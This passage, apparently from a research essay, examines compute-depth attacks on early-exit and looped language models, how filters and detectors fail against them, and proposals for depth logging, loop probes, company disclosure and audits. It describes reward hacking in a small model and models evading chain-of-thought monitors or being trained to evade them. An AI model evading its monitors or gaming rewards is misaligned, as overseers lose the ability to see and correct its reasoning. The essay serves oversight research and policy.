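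Filtering the input has a similar weakness. Gu and colleagues describe DefQ, a filter that removes fine detail from a picture as part of ordinary JPEG compression. It restored early exits for at least 85% of images attacked with DeepSloth, and its designers expected such filters to work even against an attacker who knew about them. A later study tested twelve simple filters, including JPEG compression and added noise, on a confidence rule that determines whether an image goes to the cloud. Once the attacker accounted for the filters, the attack defeated all twelve, and at least 99.8% of the attacked images went to the cloud.

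A proof could in principle do better, because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. For an image network, a useful proof would show that every picture within a certain distance of a given picture leaves at or before the third exit. *Bridging Efficiency and Safety* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2025) defines a robustness property for early-exit networks and shows that existing solvers, programs that search exhaustively for a counterexample, can check it. The solvers also completed more queries in less time on networks with early exits than on standard ones. But nobody appears to have published a certified maximum exit depth that holds against an attacker.

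*Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) proves a maximum exit depth, but only for training examples. It considers a residual network, a standard type of image classifier, whose training objective includes a penalty at every layer. If training gets close enough to the best possible result, then for a suitable threshold every training example exits by a certain depth, and that depth doesn't grow when the designer adds layers. A network with a thousand layers could therefore handle its whole training set with the first few. The theorem doesn't cover a picture with a DeepSloth perturbation, because that picture isn't a training example.

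In *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) prove limits on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. These limits depend on the average exit depth and how much the depth varies, whereas older ones depended on the maximum depth. The result is encouraging for accuracy on ordinary data, but it doesn't restrict how deep a particular input can go.

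Even a certified exit depth for images would be hard to extend to language. For an image, the proof could cover the near-copies that look the same to a person. But an attacker who writes a prompt can choose any text, so a proof about small changes to one prompt would cover very few of the prompts the attacker might send.

### Recording depth and reading the loops

Recording how many loops each token uses should add very little overhead. The serving program that Schwethelm and colleagues built already tracks every token's progress through the loop to schedule which tokens to process next. The log should record the loops that ran, not the loop that the gate selected, because the two can differ, as they do in Ouro's released code.

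One advantage of a depth log over filters that look for suspicious text is that it records every token that reaches full depth, even if the attacker disguises the prompt. Detectors for ReasoningBomb, an attack that makes models write very long chains of thought, missed 99.8% of attacks when they read only the prompt and 98.4% when they read both prompt and output.

Hostile prompts are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones by the depth they use. On one ordinary benchmark, Ouro-1.4B almost always reached the fourth loop, so an alarm that sounded whenever a token reached that loop would be useless there. Even a much better alarm would produce mostly false positives if hostile prompts were rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is hostile, an alarm that catches 99% of hostile prompts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones would catch 99 of the 100 hostile prompts in a million, but would also flag about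 10,000 ordinary ones. An attacker who needs full depth on only a few tokens would be even harder to detect. Logs are probably more useful for checking a company's claims about typical and maximum depth than for stopping an attack in progress.

An overseer could also try to read what happens inside the loop by training a probe on the hidden state after each pass. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, tested this on a looped model with only 2.3 million parameters. She trained the model with reinforcement learning on a task whose input sometimes leaked information the model could exploit to earn its reward, then fitted a probe for every pass.

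The probes got a perfect score at every loop, but they had probably just detected the leak in the input, and reading the loops added nothing. Probes on the model from before the reinforcement learning also scored perfectly, as did probes that saw only the input before it entered the loop. A single bit for whether the leak was present scored 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This is a strong argument for comparing any loop probe with a probe on the input alone, but weaker evidence that loop states are useless for monitoring. The model was tiny, and the input already contained the evidence of the exploit, so the loops could add nothing. Fatima names three other kinds of exploit for which probing the loops should help. Researchers have also recovered intermediate results from the hidden states of much larger models at filler tokens, although those models don't loop.

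### What should developers report?

Redwood Research proposes that AI companies disclose how much silent reasoning their architectures allow. The proposal has three parts:

- **Architecture:** companies regularly report the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across their most capable models, and independent evaluators verify it.
- **Evidence:** companies publish what they know about how well people can monitor these models, and outside experts see the full results and run their own tests.
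- **Policy:** companies say which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would reassure them, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company never releases. Redwood includes prototypes because a company can abandon a risky design more easily at that stage. The figures would ideally include the largest depth among models in significant use, and companies would apply the same method to open models so that outsiders could compare.

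The depth measure from Sheffield and colleagues depends on how a company intends to run its model, including the maximum number of loops if the model is looped. A company that raised that maximum from four to eight would have to report roughly twice the depth, even without retraining the model.

The proposal calls for reporting the distribution of depth across models, but depth can vary widely across tokens within one adaptive model. A report on such a model should also give the cap, the share of ordinary tokens that reach it and whether the loops share a cache. Redwood also suggests tests in which a model tries to carry out a harmful side task unnoticed, first with a simple prompt, then with an optimized prompt, and then after training to evade the monitor. These tests don't include attempts to defeat a stopping rule, but running them with every token at the cap would cover the worst case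 without anyone having to invent an attack.

A company could also report the model's results above its normal cap. This would address Greenblatt's worry that OpenAI could easily increase Astra's hidden reasoning by raising the number of loops.

### What could outsiders check?

Anyone can check these things for a model with public weights, as researchers have done with Ouro and Huginn. For a closed model, outsiders can only measure what it does without written reasoning, which doesn't establish its depth. The company can also block the requests needed for those measurements, as Anthropic did in the tests that *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes.

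An auditor inside the company could inspect the serving code, the loop limit and the depth logs. Redwood thinks the auditor may not need to see the architecture. Interviews with employees could be enough if employees had a way to tell the auditor when the company's claims were false.

Auditors who could do this may soon be available. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The arrangement relies on self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Neither agreement is known to cover architecture or depth, and no developer appears to have adopted Redwood's proposal.

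Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. A stated maximum depth would be one of the easier claims to standardize. An auditor could verify it, though it wouldn't show that the model was safe.

OpenAI has come closest to such a claim, with Pachocki's comparison of Astra's depth to GPT-4's, but the comparison doesn't commit the company to anything about later models. OpenAI also reports that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding based mostly on tests that told the model to try. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". If the company can rely less on reading the chain of thought,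 it has more reason to commit to a maximum depth and to announce any increase before it takes effect.
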